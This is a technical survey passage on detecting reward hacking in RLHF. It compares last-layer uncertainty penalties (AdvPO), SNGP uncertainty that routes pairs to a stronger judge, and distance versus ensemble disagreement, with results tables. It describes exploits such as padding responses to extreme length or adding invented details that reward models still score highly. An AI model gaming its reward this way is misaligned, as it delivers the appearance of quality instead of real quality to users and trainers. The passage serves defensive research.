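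Like Coste and colleagues' variance plot, these plots show averages, so they do not reveal whether the most uncertain responses had the largest errors. The gap also widens as PPO continues, so anything else that grows over the run, including the number of steps, would correlate with it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preference data, subtracting either the last-layer uncertainty or the smaller ensemble's disagreement from the reward. GPT-4 compared the two policies' responses, and three people voted when its verdict was a tie or changed with the order of the responses. On 100 Reddit posts, the policy with the last-layer penalty won 64 comparisons and lost 26. On 200 dialogue prompts, it won 39.5% and lost 31.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

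Their full method, AdvPO, penalizes the policy's average response instead of each response separately. It assumes the least favourable output weights that are compatible with the uncertainty, which lowers the average reward by

b √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ),

where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of a set of acceptable reference responses. If responses are unusual in different ways, their deviations partly cancel in g, and the penalty falls mainly on what they have in common. This should spare more of the good responses that happen to be unusual.

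AdvPO beat the policy trained with the ensemble penalty on 77 summaries and lost on 20. On dialogue, it won 43.0% of comparisons and lost 30.5%. Much of its lead on summaries probably came from the good reference summaries, since AdvPO also beat a version of itself without them by 74 to 17.

A last-layer distance can still miss an extreme response. The embeddings of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the values in these dimensions vary independently and normally, and padding moves a response 10 standard deviations along one dimension. The squared distance of an ordinary response averages about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91, and the padding adds 100. A threshold that 5% of ordinary responses exceed would catch only about 29% of the padded ones. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, which would make the padding easier to detect.

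### Sending unfamiliar comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use distance to decide when to use a stronger judge. Their reward model reads two responses together and estimates the difference in reward, so arbitrary offsets don't affect the estimate. When the estimate is uncertain, DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

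The uncertainty comes from a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process). It passes the model's final hidden state h through a fixed set of random cosine functions to get a vector φ. For two comparisons, the product of their φ vectors approximates a similarity that falls towards zero as their hidden states move apart. The uncertainty is

u = √( 1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ ), where Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ.

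The sum runs over the training pairs, pᵢ is the predicted preference for pair i, and τ and λ are constants. The value of u is near 1 close to the training data and rises with distance in any direction, so an extremely long response can look unfamiliar even though the training responses varied in length. This works only if the hidden state preserves the difference, so SNGP also limits how much the model's layers can distort distances.

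Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs. Its uncertainty was higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on pairs from its own dataset. Within both benchmarks, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The next table shows how much accuracy improved when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain pairs, compared with an equal number of randomly chosen pairs.

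| Benchmark | Sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertainty clearly helped to find pairs that the judge could correct. Some of the advantage may come from uncertainty being higher for mathematics and code, where the judge was far better than the reward model. Sending the judge more of those pairs would raise accuracy even if uncertainty were no higher for hard mathematics problems than for easy ones.

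RM-Bench also has easy pairs, in which style favours the better response, and hard pairs, in which it favours the worse one. With 44.1% of all pairs sent to the judge, selection by uncertainty achieved 94% of the possible improvement on easy pairs but only 60% on hard ones, compared with 56% and 42% for random selection. Uncertainty therefore helped least on the hard pairs, which are closest to exploits.

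Xu and colleagues also tuned policies with this combination of reward model and judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons. When the judge decided a similar number of comparisons chosen at random, the win rate was 28.5%. These differences are small, and the study does not compare SNGP with an ensemble.

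### Good answers far away and bad ones nearby

Distance does not measure whether a response is good. The penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of a correct and an incorrect response equally if their prediction errors are equal. At λ = 0.8, unfamiliarity has four times the weight of reward, so a response that is one standard deviation more unfamiliar than another needs a reward more than four standard deviations higher to be selected. This could exclude a correct solution to a problem that the policy rarely solves, because such a solution may look nothing like the policy's usual answers.

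Yu, Wu and Block make a similar criticism of methods that keep the distribution of selected responses close to the policy's. They argue that these methods penalize unfamiliar responses whether or not the reward model misjudges them, and so block some better ones. Their own penalty applies to individual responses and uses the reward model's features, but it can't identify which unfamiliar responses the reward model misjudges.

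Distance and disagreement can therefore fail on different responses:

| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An answer of normal length and style with an invented detail that every member rewards | A fluent but off-topic reply that only one member scores highly |
| Unfamiliar | A summary padded to ten times the usual length, which every member rewards | A correct answer to a multiplication of two five-digit numbers, with widely differing scores |

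A distance threshold can catch the padded summary, which disagreement misses because the reward models extrapolate in the same way, but it misses the off-topic reply, which disagreement can catch. Both methods would miss the invented detail and flag the correct multiplication, the kind of answer on which Lou and colleagues' ensemble disagreed strongly.

Some evidence suggests that many exploits are unfamiliar. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model whose compressed internal features keep mainly the information relevant to preferences. Exploited responses were consistently outliers among these features by Mahalanobis distance, which scales the distance in each direction by the usual variation in that direction. GPT-4 identified the exploited responses using a list of common patterns, so any exploits it missed would not have been counted. The finding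 also does not show how many outliers were good responses.

Familiar responses can cause disagreement too, although the evidence is weaker. *Pessimism's Paradox* measured both distance and disagreement on answers to GSM8K problems from three policies, which differed in how strongly their first stage of training held them to a reference model. As this constraint got stronger, the answers moved closer to the average of the reward models' training responses, but the ensemble's average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. Three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the trends could be due to chance, though the paper calls them perfectly monotonic. Some of the paper's text and diagrams also contradict the measurement by describing the same answers as far from the training data.

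Flagging a response when either signal is high would cover three of the four cells in the table but cause more false alarms. If each signal flags 5% of sound responses, the two together flag up to 10%. Requiring both to be high would reduce false alarms but miss the padded summary and the off-topic reply.
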